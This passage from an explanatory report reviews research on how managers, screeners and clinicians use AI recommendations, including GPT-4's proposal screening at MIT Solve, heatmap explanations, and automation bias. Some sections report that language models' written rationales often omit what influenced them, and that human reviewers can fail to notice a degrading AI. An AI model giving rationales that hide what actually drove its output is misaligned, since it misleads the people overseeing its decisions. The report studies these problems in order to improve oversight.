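The participants saw whether each prediction had come true, but Zara's managers saw only their own overall revenue. A manager who overrode every recommendation and still beat last year's Y might conclude that overriding works. Zara could instead show managers how close the tool's past revenue forecasts came to stores' actual revenue. The manager with the jumpers would then have some basis for deciding whether to expect the extra €48.

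A trial with real investors also casts doubt on whether explaining a recommendation increases acceptance. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) studied clients of a leading French robo-adviser, an online service that recommends investments automatically. Some clients, chosen at random, saw graphs explaining their recommended level of risk, while others saw the standard screen. The graphs did not produce the increase in adherence that earlier research suggested.

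### Algorithm aversion and a little control

Many researchers would call the behaviour at both companies algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than they do. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also use the term for a softer form, in which people prefer human judgement in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better.

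Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that managers may hesitate to use AI because a choice that was the best one at the time can look like a mistake afterwards. This is a particular problem where even good forecasts often turn out wrong. Suppose eight is the best number of raincoats to send to Boston, given the range of possible weather. If the month is dry and the store sells two, the allocator will remember the recommendation as a bad one.

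In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output, even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated this test with a different task and added an interpretable model. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, and paid a bonus for accuracy. They told participants that the model's average error was about 80 bikes.

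One group could either accept all of the model's predictions unchanged or work without it, and 51.1% chose the model. In a second group, which could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model. Some participants in each group also saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time and the type of day. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a minor benefit. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one observed.

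Letting people change the predictions also improved accuracy. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that couldn't change them, 110 in the group that could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 in a third group, where everyone saw the predictions and could change them freely.

Most of this improvement seems to come from persuading people to use the model. If the model's error on these cases was close to its usual 80, people in the first group who rejected it must have averaged an error of about 179. If those who rejected it in the second group did equally badly, those who used and adjusted its predictions averaged an error of about 85. Their adjustments would then have made the predictions slightly worse, but they still did far better than people working alone. A firm that could adopt the model's predictions directly would not gain accuracy by letting people adjust them.

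The remedy is less useful when people already have the tool but reject its advice. Zara's managers had complete control over prices, and more than half of the franchise managers' decisions still differed from the recommendations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a pricing experiment. Most participants chose to use an algorithm that recommended a price of either 1 or 4, but they often overrode it. When it recommended 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time. They followed it less often when it recommended 1, which was meant to punish competitors. The study describes participants as accepting the algorithm in principle but rejecting its specific advice, particularly when following it looked expensive.

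Bohlen's limit of 50 bikes suggests a compromise for firms in Zara's position. A firm might let managers change a recommended price by up to 10%, but require them to record a reason for any larger change. The limit would reduce the damage from the old rule, under which a manager would cut the price of the jumpers by 40%. A manager who knew that a rival chain was about to close its stores could still make a large change, and the firm could later check whether such reasons had led to better prices.

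## Choosing which projects to fund: the MIT Solve experiment

Zara and Tapestry could eventually compare their algorithms' recommendations with sales. A committee that funds new projects has less evidence, because it reads descriptions of projects that barely exist yet and seldom learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. Language models can now read these descriptions, recommend which projects to reject, and write a rationale for each recommendation.

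MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, received more than 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges. Its staff normally reject about half in a first screening, before outside judges see the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report a field experiment on this first screening in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 proposals for a challenge on access to health care, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions about them. Of these people, 72 were experts drawn from MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were community screeners, made up of 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families.

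### The rubric and the verdicts

MIT Solve's screeners apply five criteria, and a proposal that fails any of them goes no further. Three criteria, which the screeners regard as objective, are that the idea has reached the prototype stage, addresses the challenge and depends on technology. The other two, which they regard as subjective, are that the application is complete and intelligible and that it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

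Suppose a team proposes a text-message service that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine. A screener can check whether it has reached the prototype stage by looking in the application for a working version and a number of users. But two sensible screeners could read the same application and disagree about whether it deserves a reviewer's time. The division between objective and subjective criteria is not perfectly clean, because the first criterion counts as subjective even though its instructions include checks as simple as whether the application is in English.

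The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 assess every proposal on each criterion separately. Each prompt included one earlier proposal that had passed the criterion and one that had failed. GPT-4 gave a probability that the new proposal met the criterion, and the researchers treated anything below 75% as a fail. They chose that threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of the applications. If the text-message service had scored 70% for quality, it would have counted as a fail on that criterion, even though GPT-4 had rated it more likely than not to be good enough.

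GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals. It recommended rejecting 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order. In one, they saw no AI verdict. In another, they saw GPT-4's verdict on each criterion without an explanation (a black-box recommendation). In the third, they also saw a written rationale for each verdict. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

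### More rejections, and more agreement on matters of opinion

Screeners who saw GPT-4's verdicts were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. They passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with the verdict alone and 57% with the verdict and a rationale. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed, grouped by GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners in the "No AI" column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how people judged the same proposals unaided.

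| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria (11) | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on subjective criteria (17) | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The verdict alone had a large effect in every row. Adding the rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it raised agreement with GPT-4 by a further 12 percentage points. A screener who judged all 17 proposals in that row would reject about two more with the rationales than with the verdicts alone.

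One explanation is that screeners can check a claim about a prototype against the application, but can check little in a fluent paragraph about quality. However, the rationales also had fewer decisions to change on the objective criteria, because screeners who saw only the AI's verdict already rejected 82% of the proposals it recommended rejecting. On the subjective criteria, the rationales reduced the number of proposals that screeners passed against the AI's recommendation by about a fifth. An equally strong effect on the objective criteria would have been under four percentage points, too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The results therefore support the claim that rationales influenced subjective judgements better than the claim that they have no influence on objective ones.

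Experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as much as the community screeners did. The estimate for the subjective criteria is imprecise, so the rationales could have moved the community screeners appreciably more than the experts. But when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, a rationale raised the community screeners' pass rate by about 16 percentage points and the experts' by only about three. "Expert" here means someone connected with MIT Solve, who would know its standards well but might know little about tuberculosis.

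The time limit may have increased the influence of the rationales. The researchers had GPT-4 write around 200 words for each criterion, or about 1,000 words per proposal. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take over four minutes, well beyond the time limit. Screeners spent about the same time on a proposal in all three conditions, so any time they spent on the rationales left less for the application itself. An investment committee that discusses each project for an hour would face less of a trade-off.

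### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, as a rough measure of how closely screeners engaged with a proposal. They report that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection, particularly if they were shown a rationale for it. They suggest that these screeners doubted the rejection and were looking for reasons to pass the proposal.

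Their regression supports a weaker claim, that clicking was less strongly linked to rejecting these proposals among screeners with a rationale than among unaided screeners. The coefficient linking clicks to passing one of these proposals was −0.39 without AI, −0.22 with the verdict alone and −0.11 with a rationale. A negative coefficient means that people who clicked more rejected more, so even among screeners with a rationale, those who clicked a lot passed slightly fewer of these proposals than those who clicked little.

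For rejections on subjective criteria, screeners who saw only the verdict were more likely to reject a proposal the more they clicked, and this link was stronger for them than for unaided screeners. Lane and colleagues think they were searching the application for the reason behind GPT-4's verdict. Screeners who were given a rationale could stop looking. Click counts can't confirm this explanation, because they combine opening the application with opening the AI's comments.

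*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking, which measures attention more directly. Participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The researchers conclude that explanations replaced independent checking. Despite this difference in attention, the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations.

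*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that screeners' agreement with GPT-4 depended on how persuasive its rationales were and on whether the rationales for different criteria were consistent with each other. The same model wrote all five rationales from the same application, so they are not independent evidence, though their consistency can make them feel that way. A screener who treats them as independent makes much the same mistake as the radiologists who double counted the AI's evidence.

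### Judging quality without a right answer

The error in a forecast of surgery time can be measured in minutes, but nobody knows which of the 48 health proposals would have helped the most patients. If MIT Solve turns a project down, it may never learn how much that project would have helped. The researchers therefore asked MIT Solve's judges to rate the proposals and used those ratings as the standard. Each judge scored six randomly assigned proposals on four qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores for each proposal.

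They then compared the proposals that screeners passed with those they rejected. If screening works, the passed proposals should have higher ratings. The table gives this difference in rating points, calculated from the regression in the first paper.

| Quality rated by the judges | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
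| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners with AI separated strong proposals from weak ones better than unaided screeners on all four qualities. The two AI conditions differed little, and chance could easily account for the differences. This fits the 2025 analysis by Lane and colleagues, which found that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening and that rationales increased compliance without improving quality.

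A later version of the research reports worse results for rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that black-box recommendations improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". In that version, the rationales substantially increased the number of false negatives, which are proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel thought should advance. About two-thirds of the 228 screeners were students and recent graduates, although Wright calls them all experienced evaluators.

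Both findings can be true. Suppose rationales lead a screener to reject two more weak proposals and two more strong ones. The average difference in ratings between passed and rejected proposals may hardly change, but two good projects have lost their chance of funding. For a funder, rejecting a strong proposal is much worse than passing a weak one. A weak proposal that gets through wastes an hour of a judge's time and will probably fail at the next stage, but later judges cannot restore a strong one that the screeners rejected.

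In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, describes proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw a rationale.

That 40-point fall probably comes from very few proposals. Across all 17 subjective rejections, the rationales reduced overrides by about 12 points. A 40-point fall on five of the 17 would account for that entire average if the rationales had no effect on the others. The 2025 analysis is appropriately cautious in reporting that rationales "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". Funders have reason to take the risk seriously, but the experiment can't establish how often this would happen with other proposals.

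The judges' ratings are also a limited measure of quality because the judges were applying MIT Solve's standards, and GPT-4 had learned from examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. Some of the improvement may therefore be closer agreement with the organisation's taste, not better identification of projects that will succeed. If judges and past screeners share a prejudice against, say, low-tech ideas, an AI system that copies it will appear accurate. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend training screening models on projects' results after launch instead of on earlier screening decisions. That would help, although a funder has such results only for the projects it supported.

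The ratings and the rubric also measure different things. An idea with no prototype could score highly for innovativeness and impact, but the rubric requires screeners to reject it. Screeners may therefore have been following the rules correctly when they made some of the "wrong" rejections.

None of this affects the comparison of how often screeners followed GPT-4, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random and could count agreement without knowing which proposals were good. So the evidence that rationales changed decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they made decisions worse.

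### Why a rationale is not an attribution

Feature attribution measures how the output changes when the inputs change. A written rationale is more text from the same language model that gave the verdict, and no step in generating it checks what influenced the verdict.

The prompt instructed GPT-4 to explain its reasoning step by step, then give a probability, then state its confidence. A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it, so the reasoning could affect the probability that followed. If GPT-4 wrote that the text-message service had no evidence of demand, that sentence probably made a low score more likely.

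But the original application still influenced the score, in ways the rationale might not mention. In an invented example, the team's English is awkward, and GPT-4 gives the proposal 60% for quality and writes that the plan lacks detail. The researchers could correct the grammar, leave every fact unchanged and run the prompt again. If the score rose to 80%, the awkward English had made the proposal fail, and a screener who read only the rationale would have looked for missing detail. This would be a sensible test because MIT Solve receives applications from nearly every country.

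Lane and colleagues write that GPT-4's reasoning is "not a trace of actual decision-making" and describe the rationales as plausible narratives.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often language models leave an influence out of their stated reasoning. The researchers added hints to questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and checked whether the models acknowledged them. In one experiment with 660 responses, the models acknowledged the hints about 51% of the time under ordinary conditions and 86% of the time when explicitly told to disclose such influences.

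The instruction also led the models to follow the hints more often, in 53% of cases instead of 30%, and lowered their accuracy from 44% to 28%. Drawing attention to the hints may have made them more influential. A funder that simply tells its model to disclose everything could get worse recommendations, even if the rationales are more complete.

Another possible remedy is to calculate a feature attribution first and have a language model put it into words. The explanation would then be based on a measurement, provided the model reported the numbers correctly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether such narratives helped two other language models predict an AI system's output. These models were right 36% of the time with no explanation, 42% with attributions and other metrics, and 39% when they also had a narrative, but chance could explain all of these differences. Their average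 confidence was 3.3 with no explanation and 3.9 with the narrative. Because the study tested language models rather than people, it is only weak evidence of how managers would respond.

Experiments with people have found something similar. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI system's predictions but did not substantially change how accurate people were. This was true however persuasive the explanations were, and some early evidence suggested that the most persuasive ones did harm. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern.

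### Can an unfaithful rationale still be useful?

A screener may not need to know what caused GPT-4's verdict. If the rationale mentions that the applicants report no users, the screener can check this in the application, and it counts against the proposal whether or not it affected GPT-4's score. People often use colleagues' arguments this way, without asking what really led the colleagues to their views. Ayoubi recommends treating the AI's advice as a second opinion of this kind.

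The argument works best when the rationale contains facts that someone can check. A screener cannot check a sentence such as "the approach lacks the depth that reviewers expect", and the rationales had their clearest effect on the subjective criteria. Even true facts can mislead if the rationale includes only those on one side. The text-message service might have no paying users but a signed agreement with a health ministry, and a rationale for rejection could mention only the lack of paying users.

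Lane and colleagues suggest that the AI explain its judgments on objective criteria by referring to the relevant text in the application, and those on subjective criteria by offering tentative comments from several points of view. Some of the screeners they interviewed wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

De Freitas and colleagues go further and advise organisations to withhold AI rationales during screening. They also propose having the AI write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. This could protect unconventional proposals, because the persuasive writing that helped get them rejected would now support them. It would presumably help weak proposals too, so a funder would need to test whether screeners could still tell strong proposals from weak ones. The simplest test would give half the screeners each application with the AI's case for it and the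 other half the application alone, then compare the ratings of the proposals each group passed.

### The tool MIT Solve built

MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool in the first round of its challenges. According to its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the organisation received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to review by hand. It reports that the tool halved screening time while maintaining the quality of evaluation.

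These figures work out to about four minutes of human work per application and a total saving of roughly 95 hours. That helps a small staff, but it matters less than missing a few excellent projects would in a competition with up to $1 million in funding. MIT Solve warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. It also reports that AI assistance helped novice reviewers most, bringing them closer to experienced ones. This is compatible with the finding that experts and community screeners followed GPT-4's rejections about equally, because novices who make more mistakes unaided have more to gain from the same advice.

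MIT Solve describes first-round decisions as relatively objective. Three of the experiment's five criteria fit that description. Lane and colleagues recommend using language models to filter proposals on those three, although GPT-4 rejected more proposals on the other two.

A funder could check whether it is rejecting strong projects by sending a random sample of rejected applications to its judges, without telling them which applications had been rejected. Suppose MIT Solve rejects 1,450 of the 2,900 applications, and 60 of the rejected ones are strong. A sample of 100 would contain about four strong applications. At 15 minutes each, the judges would need 25 hours to read the sample, about a quarter of the time the tool saves. If the funder also recorded whether the AI or a human screener first proposed each rejection, it could learn where the mistakes came from.

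### Explaining an algorithm before anyone asks for its advice

Screeners at MIT Solve received GPT-4's recommendations without asking for them. In many firms, managers choose whether to consult an algorithm, and an explanation might instead affect that choice. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany studied this in a series of experiments on internal investment decisions, meaning how a firm spends its own money.

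FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*, by Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula, describes an experiment in which participants played a manager who had to pick the best of three options within five minutes. Some chose a machine to buy and others chose an employee to hire. The researchers made the two decisions as similar as they could, with five comparable criteria for each. For example, a machine had an annual cost and a useful life, and a candidate had an annual cost and an expected length of employment. Participants could pay a small fee for an algorithm's recommendation and were free to ignore it. They earned more for a better choice.

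With no explanation, about 50% of participants asked for advice on the machine but only about 20% on the new employee. Explaining the algorithm's general benefits raised requests in the hiring decision to nearly the same level as for the machine, but made no difference to the machine decision. A more technical explanation was better than none but less effective than the general one. AICPA & CIMA's *Algorithm Aversion in Internal Investment Decision-Making* (2025), the accounting bodies' summary of the research, also concludes that explaining general benefits encourages adoption more than technical detail does.

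The explanation that worked best gave five reasons why the organisation's management thought it was beneficial to request the algorithm's advice. Participants read it before deciding whether to ask for that advice, so it could not explain why the algorithm preferred a particular candidate. Some participants may have found the reasons convincing, and others may have done what their fictional employer seemed to want. Testing an endorsement from management without reasons would show how much of the effect came from the reasons.

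The researchers measured how often people asked for advice, but asking more often is not always better. A participant who could already identify the best machine from five criteria would have wasted money on the advice. Almost 80% of those who asked took the recommendation into account in some way, but an acceptance rate doesn't show whether their choices improved.

Buying a machine is also closer than hiring to most decisions about which projects to fund, and the explanation had no effect on requests when the decision was about a machine. On this evidence, a finance director who wants managers to consult an algorithm about capital spending has little reason to begin with a presentation on its benefits. The director could give managers better grounds for deciding when to ask by comparing the returns on past investments that followed the algorithm's advice with the returns on those that went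 against it, as long as the two groups were similar at the outset.

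## Can expert reviewers catch the AI's mistakes? Factory inspection and heart sounds

MIT Solve's screeners may have rejected good projects on GPT-4's advice, but nobody could be certain which rejections were mistakes. Experiments on inspection and diagnosis largely avoid this problem. Researchers can verify whether a circuit board is missing a component, for example, so they can count how many of an AI system's errors a reviewer catches.

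The people in these experiments were factory workers, radiologists and other clinicians, not managers. They typically judge many similar cases in quick succession, while a manager may spend a week on one budget. The results still matter for management because a firm that asks managers to approve AI forecasts assumes they will notice the wrong ones, and it can seldom check whether they do. The experts had years of practice and the object or recording in front of them, whereas a manager reviewing a forecast for next year has less practice and less direct evidence.

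### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran their first experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each of 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, in at most 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the places the AI flagged as possibly defective.

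In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. They too received either a score alone or a score with a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which in the factory is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would be right about 86% of the boards but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

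| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI outputs rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Radiology** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
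| Right AI outputs accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong AI outputs rejected | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

In the factory, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them, and workers took about five seconds per board either way. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers without heatmaps rejected about four wrong outputs and 13 right ones, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting everything. Those with heatmaps rejected nearly five wrong outputs and about three right ones. The heatmaps therefore helped each worker catch about half an extra AI mistake on average, but their main benefit was that workers overruled the AI about ten fewer times when it was right.

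### Why workers could check the heatmap

The factory AI compares each photograph with pictures of faultless boards, and the heatmap colours the places that differ most. A worker can compare a coloured spot with the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a component is missing or the camera has only picked up some dust. Because workers can check the board themselves, they don't need to understand or trust the model. The check also seems to require little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

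A feature attribution for a cost forecast gives a manager much less to check. "Late design changes: +12 points" describes the model's calculation, and the manager can't look at the project and see those 12 points.

The X-ray heatmap falls in between. It coloured the regions that mattered most to the model's prediction, but the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion for comparison. A coloured patch could direct them to a shadow, but they still had to do the original task of deciding whether it was a lesion. If the AI missed a lesion, the colours might draw attention away from it. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected slightly fewer of the AI's wrong outputs than those without. The AI made only five errors here too, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch mistakes.

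Whether the radiologists improved on the AI depends on how serious each kind of error is. Radiologists with heatmaps found about 6.3 of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the AI found five. But they also raised about ten false alarms to the AI's three, and were right about fewer X-rays overall, roughly 40 of the 50 compared with 45. For each additional X-ray with a lesion that they found, they raised about five more false alarms. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed lesion more serious than an unnecessary CT scan, so the extra false alarms may well be worthwhile. A head of department who investigates warnings about projects has to make a similar choice.

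Other evidence on medical heatmaps is less encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

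Reviewers did much worse in a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

Only six of the 48 physicians said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. This is strange because they must have overridden the AI in more than half of the cases in the last block. The AI was always wrong in that block, so every correct answer was an override.

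A reviewer who doesn't learn the right answers can detect a decline in the AI's reliability only by disagreeing with it more often. Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The physician and the AI will agree in 70% of cases when the AI is 90% reliable and in 55% when it is 60% reliable. Over 20 cases, that is a drop from 14 agreements to 11, which a few difficult patients could also produce. If the AI is always wrong, they will agree in only five of the 20 cases, which should be obvious. But a physician whose own answers shift towards the AI's will see fewer disagreements, and one who lacks confidence may assume the disagreements are the physician's own mistakes.

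A manager who receives two forecasts a month would need ten months to see 20 of them, and would learn the outcomes later still.

The researchers call their results initial evidence. They tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched audio and visual cues. This may have made the sounds harder to classify, so the AI may not account for the whole fall to 58%.

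The study favours monitoring by the organisation, which can find patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely suggests that firms also plant known errors among the outputs and measure how many of them reviewers catch. If managers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Even this imprecise estimate is more informative than a log showing that someone clicked "approve" every time. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since a misplaced decimal point in a budget is much easier to spot than a missing item.

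### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias shows most clearly when a wrong AI answer leads people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. Measuring this requires a comparison group without AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included one in a study of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. On meals that a simulated AI got wrong, people without it were right 49% of the time, while those who saw its suggestion with an explanation were right 8% of the time.

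Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

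Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The researchers showed nine readers brain scans on which the AI had raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. That group was very small, so the result can't show that experienced readers in general are unaffected by false alarms.

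People sometimes follow bad advice even when they distrust it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They may have found these recommendations plausible or too difficult to check.

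These are all mistakes people make by following wrong advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* also describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. For example, a project manager might ignore a supplier's missed deliveries because the dashboard is still green.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. One group in the heart-sound study did this, and it did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, so chance may explain some of that gap, but the result is not evidence that deciding first protects against a failing system.

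Earlier results from Buçinca and colleagues were more favourable. They tested three designs meant to make people think: deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, and seeing it only on request. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In these cases, people using the designs were also right more often, 27% of the time instead of 8%, though still much less often than people without AI.

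But across all the meals, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the people who had to think must have made less use of the AI's correct suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found the same trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. The table covers the findings that experts were least likely to disagree on.

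| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Decided first | 94% | 66% |

The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that initially conflicted with the AI's. In effect, deciding first gave more weight to the radiologists' judgment, which was no advantage overall because the AI was more accurate than they were in this study.

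A firm has more to gain from this arrangement when its managers have information the model lacks, as the car-parts merchants did about new products. The algorithm is usually better at forecasting for established parts, so deciding first could just make a buyer more attached to a worse forecast.

The order can influence the AI as well as the person. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

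Everett and colleagues then examined a sample of the cases. When clinicians had entered their answers first, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases. A manager who tells a language model "I expect to finish on 15 March" before asking for a forecast may likewise get the same date back and mistake it for confirmation. The manager can avoid this by recording the estimate where the model can't read it.

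### When checking costs less than redoing the work

These results suggest that review is useful only when the reviewer can verify the AI's claim with less effort than redoing the task. The factory workers could look at one coloured spot instead of searching the entire board, but the radiologists had to redo much of the original work.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the role of effort in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which could explain its answer by marking a path. The explanation reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, where solving the maze took little more effort than checking the path. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when participants earned more for a correct answer.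 This suggests that people decide whether to check AI advice partly by weighing the effort involved, and that a firm can influence this decision.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compared 29 results from earlier studies of AI explanations. Five involved explanations that let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence also outperformed both. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, so the pattern supports their theory but is not an independent test of it.

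They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision if the person can verify the answer. A marked path that leads to the exit proves that the exit can be reached, however the AI found the path. The same applies to the checkable facts in GPT-4's rationales at MIT Solve.

The saving in time is easy to calculate. If redoing a task takes *r* minutes, checking takes *c* minutes, and a share *s* of outputs pass the check, then checking everything and redoing the failures takes an average of

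*c* + (1 − *s*)*r*

minutes per output. This is less than *r* only if *c* is less than *sr*. Suppose a cost estimate takes 60 minutes to redo and 80% of the AI's estimates pass. A ten-minute check brings the average to 22 minutes, but a 50-minute check brings it to 62, so the firm would do better without the AI. The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. A manager who skims an estimate for two minutes and finds nothing wrong has saved time without verifying it.

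### A delay forecast, a budget and a supplier

A delay forecast mostly doesn't meet this condition. A manager who sees a 49% chance of a long delay can quickly confirm that the schedule contains 11 long lags or that a permit is late. But these facts don't verify the probability, and the manager can't tell from the building site today whether the project will finish on time. Even the eventual outcome won't show whether the 49% was right, because it is compatible with either result.

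The manager can check the tool's record instead. If about half of the past projects with forecasts near 50% overran, the manager can have some confidence in the tool, though this doesn't identify which forecasts are wrong. Fok and Weld argue that people should rely on either themselves or the AI, whichever they can expect to be more accurate, and that one unlucky result doesn't make the choice wrong. For delay forecasts, regularly reviewing the tool's record will probably catch more problems than having the manager approve every forecast, except when the manager knows something about a particular project that the tool doesn't take into account.

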